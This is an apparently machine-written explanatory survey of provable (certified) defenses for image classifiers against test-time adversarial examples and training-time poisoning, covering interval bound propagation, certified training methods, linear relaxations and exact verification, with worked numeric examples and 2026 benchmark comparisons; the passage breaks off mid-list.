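# Provable defenses against test-time adversarial examples, and why they have advanced faster than provable defenses against training-time attacks

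## What a certified defense guarantees at test time and at training time

In adversarial machine learning, a certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given model prediction. A test-time attack, also called evasion, alters the input to a trained model, while a training-time attack, also called data poisoning, alters the examples the model learns from. Certified defenses exist against both, but those against test-time attacks are more mature.

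An image classifier can be attacked at test time or at training time. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as ship, truck and cat. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. In a test-time attack, the opponent starts with a ship photograph that the trained classifier labels correctly and slightly changes some of those numbers until the classifier labels it a truck. The altered image, called an adversarial example, looks the same to a person as the original. In a training-time attack, the opponent instead puts perhaps 20 altered or mislabelled pictures among the 50,000 training images, and the model trained on that collection labels the original ship photograph a truck.

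*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning attacks by their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy in general, while targeted poisoning produces errors on particular inputs. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless the test input contains a trigger that the attacker chose in advance. The paper's example is a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view.

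### The two guarantees

In this section, f is the trained classifier, x is a test image, and D is the training set. The training procedure is A, so training on D produces the model A(D).

| | Test time | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | the test image x | the training set D |
| What stays fixed | the trained weights | the test image x and the procedure A |
| What the proof establishes | f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x | A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ that differs from D in at most r examples |
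| Unit of the limit | distance between two images | number of training examples |

The threat model is the set of changes the attacker can make. A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside that set, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a rotated photograph. Because the proof covers every change in the set, it holds regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defenses, therefore assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and all its weights.

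Their survey also expresses the test-time guarantee as a minimization problem. A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. For each rival class, the problem is to find the allowed image x′ that minimizes the true class's lead over that rival. If the smallest lead is above zero for every rival, no allowed image can change the prediction.

The training-time guarantee covers only the model's predictions. Training on D′ may well produce quite different weights, but the certificate still holds as long as both models give x the same label. The guarantee does require that D determine a single model. Ordinary training shuffles the data and starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data can produce models that label x differently, even without an attacker. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) removed this problem by sorting the training examples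 and fixing the random seed, which makes the model a deterministic function of its data.

The meaning of r also depends on how researchers count differences between training sets. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions, so an altered image counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. A radius of ten therefore covers ten added images but only five altered ones. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, consider an attacker who can only replace examples, and they count each replacement once. Threat models also differ in what the attacker may do to a chosen example. Some allow any content and any label, while others allow only a small change to the pixels or only a change of label.

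In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training set and later adds a trigger to the test image. Rose and Oprea treat the training set and the test image as one joint input with four limits: the number of altered training examples, the size of the change to each one's features, the size of the change to its label, and the size of the change to the test image. A prediction is robust if it stays the same for every joint input within all four limits. Setting the first limit to zero gives the test-time guarantee, and setting the last to zero gives a training-time guarantee. A model that tolerates 20 altered examples when the test image is clean may tolerate fewer when the test image can also change, so Rose and Oprea describe a region of tolerable attacks instead of a single radius.

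### Distances between images

The test-time guarantee depends on how one measures the distance between x and x′. Suppose an image has two grey pixels, with values 100 and 50 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the attacker changes them to 103 and 46. The pixels have changed by 3 and 4.

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, here 4.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(3² + 4²) = 5.
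- The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that changed, here 2.

An attacker who changes only one pixel, from 100 to 105, produces distances of 5, 5 and 1. This attack is larger than the previous one under ℓ∞ but smaller under ℓ0. A limit on ℓ∞ suits faint noise spread over a whole picture, while a limit on ℓ0 suits large changes to a few pixels.

Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write limits as fractions such as ε = 8/255. Under that ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 100 can become any whole number from 92 to 108, and every other value not close to black or white also has 17 options. This allows around 10^3,780 possible images, too many to check one at a time, so a certificate has to be a proof.

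Limits measured with different distances can't be compared directly. If all 3,072 values move by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, for larger photographs, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

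The older way to judge a defense is to attack it and report how often the attack fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) exposed the weakness of this method. It examined nine defenses without certificates from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. The developers of each had argued that it would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Attacks at the time mostly followed the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient missing, random or uselessly small, so these attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the broken gradients with smooth approximations and averaged over the random ones, which defeated six defenses completely and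 one partly. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, is a typical case. Its developers had reported 46% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the new attack reduced that to 9%. The two defenses that kept their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

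The number of peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective has since grown to over thirty, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). *AutoAdvExBench* also reports that researchers now hardly regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, and that published attack papers tend to defeat eight to thirteen at once.

Poisoning defenses have had similar trouble. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks that defeat data sanitization, which means searching the training set for suspicious examples and deleting them. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already argued that the space of possible poisons is nearly limitless, so stopping the known ones doesn't show that a defense will stop a new one. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry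 at test time, where the defender has to show that no attack works but an attacker needs only one that does.

### Radius, accuracy, soundness and completeness

A verifier is the procedure that issues certificates. An input's certified radius is the largest attack size the verifier can certify for that input. This radius is a distance for test-time attacks and a number of training examples for training-time attacks.

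A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. For example, suppose a linear classifier labels a two-pixel image "light" when 3 times the first pixel plus 4 times the second exceeds some threshold, and the sum for one image is 10 above that threshold. The ℓ2 distance from this image to the nearest one on the boundary is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2. A verifier that reports a radius of 2 is sound and complete here. One that reports 1.5 is sound but incomplete, because it fails to certify images at distances between 1.5 and 2, which are also safe. One that reports 2.5 is unsound, because an attacker can flip the answer with a change of size 2.1.

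Li and colleagues note that an incomplete verifier may fail to return a certificate either because an attack exists or because the bound is too loose to rule one out. Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and call the incomplete ones "certification", while Li and colleagues use "verification" for both. Soundness and completeness also apply to guarantees about training, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework that is sound and complete for standard, unmodified training procedures.

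A defense that is sound on paper can also be unsound when implemented, because proofs use exact real numbers while computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) therefore distinguishes the ideal radius from the candidate radius that a program computes. Li and colleagues cite two teams who found that rounding made some complete verifiers unsound in ways an attacker could exploit.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at the stated attack size. Without the correctness requirement, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything would score 100%, because its answer never changes and its certified radius is therefore infinite on every image. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, the share of test images that show cats.

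Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly even under the best known attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a sound verifier proves that no allowed change can alter the label. For the same model, test inputs and threat model, certified accuracy can never be higher than empirical robust accuracy, because a certified input withstands every allowed attack, including the known ones. It may be lower, because an input can survive all known attacks and still lack a certificate.

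Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, still classifies 60 correctly under attack, and has certificates for 45. Its true robust accuracy, against the best possible attack, is between 45% and 60%. A better verifier can raise the lower bound, and a better attack can lower the upper one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an image that withstood a strong attack but was not robust. A gradient attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's classification of a handwritten 8 within a limit of ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search within the same limit found a version that the network classified as a 2.

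*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) defines certified error as the share of test images for which some allowed change produces a wrong label. This share is usually too hard to compute directly for large networks, so the experiments follow Cohen and colleagues in calculating a conservative radius for each image and using these radii to estimate the error at any attack size.

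### One prediction or total error, certain or nearly certain

Each guarantee above covers one prediction. An older type of poisoning result bounds the overall error on the test data. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues derive an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attacker can cause by adding a given fraction of poisoned points. Levine and Feizi point out that such results assume that the clean training data and the test data come from similar distributions, which a certificate for a specific input does not need to assume.

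The two types of guarantee protect against different attackers. Suppose a proof guarantees at most 10% error on 10,000 test images. An attacker may still make the model misclassify up to 1,000 of them, possibly including the only one the attacker cares about. Total-error bounds are therefore useful against an attacker who wants to degrade the model in general, but help little when a person depends on a single decision.

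Certificates for individual predictions can be combined to bound the error on the test set they cover. If 70% of the test images are correctly classified and certified at r = 5, then any model trained on a permitted D′ classifies at least those images correctly. The bound is probably pessimistic, because each certificate covers the worst poisoning for its own image, while a real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all the images.

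Certificates also differ in certainty. A deterministic verifier never certifies a false claim, apart from rounding errors. A probabilistic verifier relies on random sampling, and that sampling gives it a small probability of being wrong, usually written α. Cohen and colleagues set α = 0.001 in most of their experiments, so for any image the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the classifier was not robust. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. The inequality between certified and empirical accuracy then holds only up to errors of this size, so Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy. Li and colleagues require the limit on the probability of error to hold for every input, so an attacker cannot find an image for which the probability is higher.

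## Interval bounds and the networks trained to satisfy them

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of any method for bounding the true class's lead over a rival. It replaces each number in the network with a range. A pixel of 0.50 under a limit of ε = 0.03 becomes the range from 0.47 to 0.53. The verifier then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output, ending with a range for the lead. If the bottom of that range is above zero for every rival, the verifier issues a certificate.

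### Passing ranges through a network

Image classifiers in this field mostly alternate between linear layers and ReLU layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. A ReLU layer replaces every negative number in its input with zero.

For a linear layer, Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming ranges by their centres μ and radii r, so each range runs from μ − r to μ + r. The outgoing ranges are then:

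- new centre = Wμ + b
- new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius is multiplied by |W| because an attacker can raise inputs with positive weights and lower inputs with negative weights. For a ReLU layer it is easier to use the two ends of the range. A range from l to u becomes one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

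These rules apply to any uncertain number, and Sosnin and colleagues use them on model weights to bound the effect of poisoned training data.

Each rule gives the exact range for a single neuron when its inputs can vary independently. After the first layer, a neuron's inputs usually depend on each other, so the bounds become loose. Suppose a small network receives x = (1, 0.5) and the attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the true class's score minus the only other class's score is h1 − h2 − 0.7.

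- The sum x1 + x2 has centre 1.5 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so h1 is between 1.3 and 1.7.
- The difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.5 and the same radius of 0.2, so h2 is between 0.3 and 0.7.
- The lead has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.3 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it is between −0.1 and 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so the verifier issues no certificate, even though the prediction is safe. Both neurons' inputs stay positive throughout, so the ReLUs change nothing and h1 − h2 equals 2·x2. The lead is therefore 2·x2 − 0.7, which is at least 0.1 because x2 is at least 0.4.

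The interval calculation misses this because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. Its worst case combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. But h1 falls to 1.3 only if x1 is 0.9, and h2 rises to 0.7 only if x1 is 1.1, so the two can't happen together. For small ε, the interval bound on the lead is 0.3 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. Intervals can therefore certify this prediction only for ε below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. In a deeper network, each later layer starts from ranges that already include impossible combinations, so the error tends to grow.

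Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost dependency by merging the subtraction of class scores into the last linear layer. Suppose the true class's score is 2h and the rival's is h, with h between 1 and 2. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst lead of 2 − 2 = 0. Subtracting the scores first gives a lead of h, which is at least 1. In their experiments, this change gave a small but consistent improvement.

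### Turning the bound into a training loss

Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify much about a network trained in the ordinary way. But different weights can compute the same function, and the bounds are much tighter for some weights than for others. Near x = (1, 0.5), the two-neuron network above gives the same lead as a network with one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x2), and a lead of 2h − 0.7. For this smaller network, the interval calculation gives the exact range, 0.1 to 0.5. Certified training includes the bound in the loss, which steers the network towards weights like these.

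For each training image, Gowal and colleagues take the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the true class at its lower bound and every rival at its upper bound. They then apply cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, to both the actual scores and these worst-case scores:

L = κ · (loss on actual scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on worst-case scores)

With two classes, the cross-entropy for a lead of m is log(1 + e^(−m)). In the two-neuron network, the actual lead of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.554, the lowest lead an attacker can cause (0.1) gives 0.644, and the interval bound of −0.1 gives 0.744. The loss computed from the interval bound is never lower than the loss under the best possible attack, so reducing it in training lowers the upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause.

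Computing the bound takes about as much work as running the network twice on an input, because each linear layer needs one matrix multiplication for the centres and another for the radii. Gowal and colleagues timed a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval training and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, which ran seven attack steps per image. A method by Wong and colleagues that used a tighter convex relaxation took two minutes.

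Training at the full ε from the start works badly, because the ranges are very wide before the weights have adapted. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the actual scores and the loss is the ordinary training loss. They then raise ε slowly to its target, which they found necessary in their experiments. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2, so the weight on the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1/2, which improved accuracy on unaltered images. Several later methods dropped the gradual change in κ. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restored it and found it crucial for the best results with the older methods.

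Networks trained this way adapt closely to the bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04%, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier result. They computed that figure with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image, but intervals alone certified 31.56%. At 2/255 the network adapted less closely to the bound, and the exact solver raised certified accuracy from 44.12% to 50.02%.

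### Why looser bounds often train better

Tighter bounds overestimate the attacker's power less, but at large radii, training with them has mostly produced worse networks. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 images with intervals and 20.79% in their own run of the convex relaxation. Network size may explain part of this difference, because the convex method required too much computation for the largest network they trained with intervals. At 2/255, their two figures were almost identical.

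*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarizes two explanations. Jovanović and colleagues, who called the effect the paradox of certified training, attribute it to optimization. Interval bounds consist of sums, absolute values and maxima, so they change continuously as the weights change. Some tighter relaxations replace each ReLU with straight lines and switch between lines as the neuron's range shifts. A tiny change in a weight can then make the bound jump, which hinders gradient descent. Mao and colleagues attribute the effect to how the networks adapt to training. They found that interval training tightens a network's interval bounds, as in the one-neuron version of the example, while training with other relaxations does not.

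Neither explanation implies that loose bounds are valuable in themselves. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites recent work in which tighter relaxations gave networks greater representational power, as well as attempts to make such training easier to optimize. The effect of tighter bounds also depends on the radius. CROWN-IBP is an intermediate method that uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the final output. After careful tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, it certified 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, against 55.99% for plain intervals. At 8/255, plain intervals did better, certifying 35.35% against 34.41% for CROWN-IBP, and CROWN-IBP did best at that radius when it moved almost entirely to intervals by the end of training.

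### Combining attacks with intervals

Pure interval training substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a well-tuned interval-trained network classifies about 67% of these images correctly, compared with about 88% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Keeping every range narrow restricts the weights more than robustness alone requires.

The ideal training loss would be the exact loss under the best possible attack, but computing it is too expensive. An actual attack gives a value that may be too low, because a stronger attack may exist. Intervals give a value that may be too high. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two:

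L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_interval

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. In the two-neuron network, the loss is 0.644 under a perfect attack and 0.744 under intervals, so α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.654. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if raising a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss without ever decreasing it. The useful values of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 for their own mixed loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they reduced α, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

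A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. To prove robustness, researchers run a verifier on the trained network, and these networks need a strong one. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% with fast, incomplete verification and 63.24% with a complete verifier. At 8/255, the complete verifier added less than one percentage point.

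Other methods combine attacks and intervals at different places:

- **SABR** first finds an adversarial example, then calculates intervals for a small box around it that lies within the allowed region. In the two-neuron network the worst input has x2 = 0.4, so a box of radius 0.02 might be centred on (1, 0.42). Its interval bound on the lead is 0.06, between the full interval bound of −0.1 and the true minimum of 0.1.
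- **TAPS** divides the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and then runs an attack on the second part, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate. STAPS does the same from a small box like SABR's.
- **CC-DIST**, De Palma's 2026 method, adds a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Its base is CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that averages the attacked and worst-case leads before computing the loss. CC-DIST also penalizes the student network when its features, the numbers entering the last layer, differ from the teacher's. The penalty covers both the student's features under attack and the interval bounds on them.
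- **AD-CERT**, from Melis and colleagues, keeps the MTL-IBP formula but replaces the attack loss. The student sees the attacked image and tries to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered image. The teacher has no part in the interval term.

Melis and colleagues argue that the teacher's probabilities are a less demanding target than the correct label. If the teacher gives a ship photograph a 90% chance of being a ship and a 10% chance of being a truck, the student's loss is lowest when its ship score exceeds its truck score by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. When the student is trained on the label "ship" instead, a larger lead always reduces the loss.

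### Results in 2026

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with earlier methods in June 2026. Their teacher and student were both seven-layer convolutional networks, the usual design in this literature. For verification they used α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines linear bounds with a search through separate cases. The table lists standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), then certified accuracy.

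| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
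| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Adding attacks to the loss helps most at the two smaller radii. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about nine points higher than that of plain interval training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and about eight points higher on TinyImageNet, and its standard accuracy is much higher on both. At 8/255, certified accuracy rises by only 0.56 points.

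The ranking among the newest methods is less certain. De Palma trained CC-DIST six times at 8/255 and obtained an average certified accuracy of 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50 points. The 35.52% in the table comes from one of those runs, so AD-CERT's 0.32-point lead over it could easily be due to chance.

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-DIST with the same teacher, software and verifier as AD-CERT. At 2/255, AD-CERT scored 65.20% and CC-DIST scored 59.80%. However, CC-DIST used settings chosen for AD-CERT and scored almost five points below De Palma's published result. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison is better evidence that CC-DIST is sensitive to its settings or teacher than that AD-CERT is five points better.

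Tuning has distorted comparisons in this field for years. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under the same conditions, found that after systematic tuning almost all of them beat their published results, and the newer methods had a much smaller advantage over the older ones. The table's figures for plain intervals, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP come from this benchmark.

Kaulen and colleagues went further and ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. They kept every configuration whose standard or certified accuracy could not be raised without lowering the other, rather than choosing one winner. On TinyImageNet, their tuned MTL-IBP had a standard accuracy of 39.75% and a certified accuracy of 30.67%. Its certified accuracy was about 2.5 points above AD-CERT's, although MTL-IBP is two years older. Tuned SABR certified 28.86%, compared with 20.96% in the table. On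 CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their best listed result was 64.54%, slightly below AD-CERT's 65.08%. They did not test AD-CERT or CC-DIST, which might also improve with the same amount of tuning.

Many published figures are probably also too high because researchers choose training settings by checking results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues found that this practice is common, and they followed it in their main experiments to keep the numbers comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, every set of results was worse at 2/255, and almost every one was worse at 8/255. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, because each one is a proof about a fixed network, but tuning on the test set inflates the estimate of what share of new images the same network would certify.

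### Robust networks that verifiers cannot certify

The teachers in these experiments resist attacks better than their students, but verifiers can certify their robustness on almost no images. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a standard accuracy of 88.23% and classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Given up to ten minutes per image, the verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and the student on 64.4%. At 8/255 the figures were 0.0% for the teacher and 35.8% for the student.

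Melis and colleagues had similar difficulty certifying the teachers they trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none of them for any teacher. Ten images are too few to estimate certified accuracy precisely, and on De Palma's larger sample one TinyImageNet teacher had a certified accuracy of 17.4%.

The true robust accuracy of De Palma's 2/255 teacher could be anywhere between its low certified figure and the 73% that survived attack. Verification is difficult because of the number of cases. When a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, its ReLU may output zero or pass its input through unchanged. A complete verifier may have to examine both possibilities, so each such neuron can double the number of cases. Interval training keeps ranges narrow, which leaves fewer of these neurons,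 and *CTBENCH* found that certified networks also have fewer active neurons.

### Where interval training has stalled

At 8/255, a better verifier would hardly raise certified accuracy. AD-CERT's student classifies 36.69% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack and is certified on 35.84%, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. The student loses accuracy during training instead, mostly on unaltered images. Its standard accuracy is 53.69%, almost 20 points below its teacher's 73.55%, while its accuracy under attack is only about five points below the teacher's.

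Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified accuracy at larger radii has improved only marginally since interval training began. At 8/255, all four main methods they tuned, including plain interval training, contributed to the best available combinations of standard and certified accuracy. They also found that retraining with different random seeds could shift results by about half a point, nearly the whole range of certified accuracies in the table's 8/255 column. SortNet, a network designed so that its output can change only slowly, reaches 40.39% at this radius, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there.

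Larger datasets are also difficult. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and certified 6.13% of them at a radius of 1/255. In 2026, CC-DIST certified 14.12% at the same image size and radius, with a standard accuracy of 28.62%.

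## Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound verification

Other verifiers track some or all of the dependencies between neurons that interval bounds leave out, which takes more computation. The most precise ones find the true class's smallest lead exactly.

### Exact verification

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function of the pixels. Finding the smallest lead is then a linear program, which means minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Solvers handle even large linear programs quickly, but n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, and each combination needs its own linear program.

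*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which allows up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations. Earlier specialized tools could verify only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex avoids checking most of these combinations by first ignoring the ReLU constraints and solving only the linear part. It then repairs the ReLUs whose outputs are wrong, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when necessary.

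No such shortcut is likely to work on every network. Katz and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on a long list of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these is deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A ReLU network can represent such a formula if each input between 0 and 1 stands for a variable:

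- For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs zero for every true-or-false choice that satisfies the clause, and 1 for the one choice that doesn't.
- The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out fractional values.

An input that makes all these quantities zero exists only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every formula quickly.

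Mixed-integer programming represents the two states of a ReLU with a variable d, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and z can be anywhere from −1 to 2. The constraints are:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 2d,  h ≤ z + 1 − d

If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If d = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Only undecided ReLUs, whose input range includes both negative and positive values, need a variable like this. Researchers have also encoded training runs as mixed-integer programs to certify models against poisoning.

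### The triangle relaxation

The whole-number variables make the problem hard, so a faster method lets d take any value between 0 and 1. This is a relaxation because it allows combinations of z and h that the real ReLU can't produce. The resulting minimum may be too low but never too high, so any certificate based on it is sound.

For a given z, the largest h that the relaxed constraints allow occurs where 2d = z + 1 − d. This gives d = (z + 1)/3, and therefore:

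h ≤ (2/3)z + 2/3

This upper line runs from z = −1, h = 0 to z = 2, h = 2. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle of area 1. The interval rule allows any h from 0 to 2 for any z from −1 to 2, which is a rectangle of area 6.

The triangle has two lower edges, but fast methods use a single lower bound, h ≥ αz, where α is any number between 0 and 1. This bound is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. For an active ReLU, the upper and lower bounds are both h = z, and for an inactive one, both are h = 0.

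### Substituting backwards

CROWN, a method from 2018, uses these lines to bound the lead directly in terms of the pixels. It starts with the lead as a linear expression in the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It repeats this layer by layer, moving backward, until only pixels remain. The final expression is easy to minimize by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the result.

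In the earlier two-neuron example, where the lead is h1 − h2 − 0.7, both ReLUs stay active at ε = 0.1, so the linear bounds on them are exact. Backward substitution therefore gives the lead's true minimum, 0.1, whereas interval bounds gave −0.1.

With an undecided ReLU, the bound is no longer exact. Suppose the constant in the lead changes from −0.7 to +0.7 and ε rises to 0.75, so x1 is between 0.25 and 1.75 and x2 is between −0.25 and 1.25. The first ReLU's input, x1 + x2, is still never negative, but the second one's, x1 − x2, now ranges from −1 to 2. Because h2 has a negative coefficient in the lead, the upper line replaces it:

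lead ≥ (x1 + x2) − [(2/3)(x1 − x2) + 2/3] + 0.7 = (1/3)x1 + (5/3)x2 + 1/30

The minimum of this expression is −0.3, compared with −1.3 from intervals and a true minimum of 0.2. The linear bound is much tighter than the interval bound but still fails to certify a safe prediction.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived a similar calculation from linear-programming duality. Every linear program that minimizes has a dual, a second linear program that maximizes. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, so a verifier doesn't need to find the best one. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through the network produces such a solution. In the example above, replacing h2 with its upper line amounts to giving that line's inequality a dual weight of 1.

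### The convex barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much verifiers could gain from solving this kind of relaxation exactly. They showed that one framework covered all the linear-programming relaxations they knew of, in both the original and the dual form, and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute its best possible bounds for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, some normally and some for robustness. The exact solutions hardly narrowed the gap between what existing verifiers could certify and what a strong gradient attack failed to break.

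The modified example shows the same limit on a small scale. With the triangle relaxation, the exact solution of the linear program is −0.3, so choosing better lines or optimizing for longer cannot raise the bound.

A verifier can pass this barrier with a tighter relaxation. The triangle depends only on the difference x1 − x2 and ignores the separate values of x1 and x2. A relaxation that uses both values can include the inequality:

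h2 ≤ x1 − x2/3 + 1/6

This holds at all four corners of the input region, and so throughout it, because a ReLU of a linear expression is convex. Substituting it gives a lead of at least (4/3)x2 + 8/15, whose minimum is the true value of 0.2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed single-neuron relaxations of this type. In its experiments, a fast bound-propagation algorithm using them certified more than the best algorithm limited to triangles.

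Semidefinite relaxations also capture relationships between neurons. They describe a ReLU by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, then treat each product of two variables as an entry in a matrix. The solver requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of genuine products meets. These bounds can be much tighter than the triangle's, but the matrix has a row and a column for each neuron. For a network with 10,000 neurons, it has 100 million entries, which makes the method impractical for most image classifiers.

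### Branch and bound

The most successful verifiers keep the cheap linear bounds and divide the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, the verifier behind most of the certified accuracies in the previous section, works roughly as follows:

1. It computes a linear bound on the lead over the whole region of allowed inputs and issues a certificate if the bound is positive.
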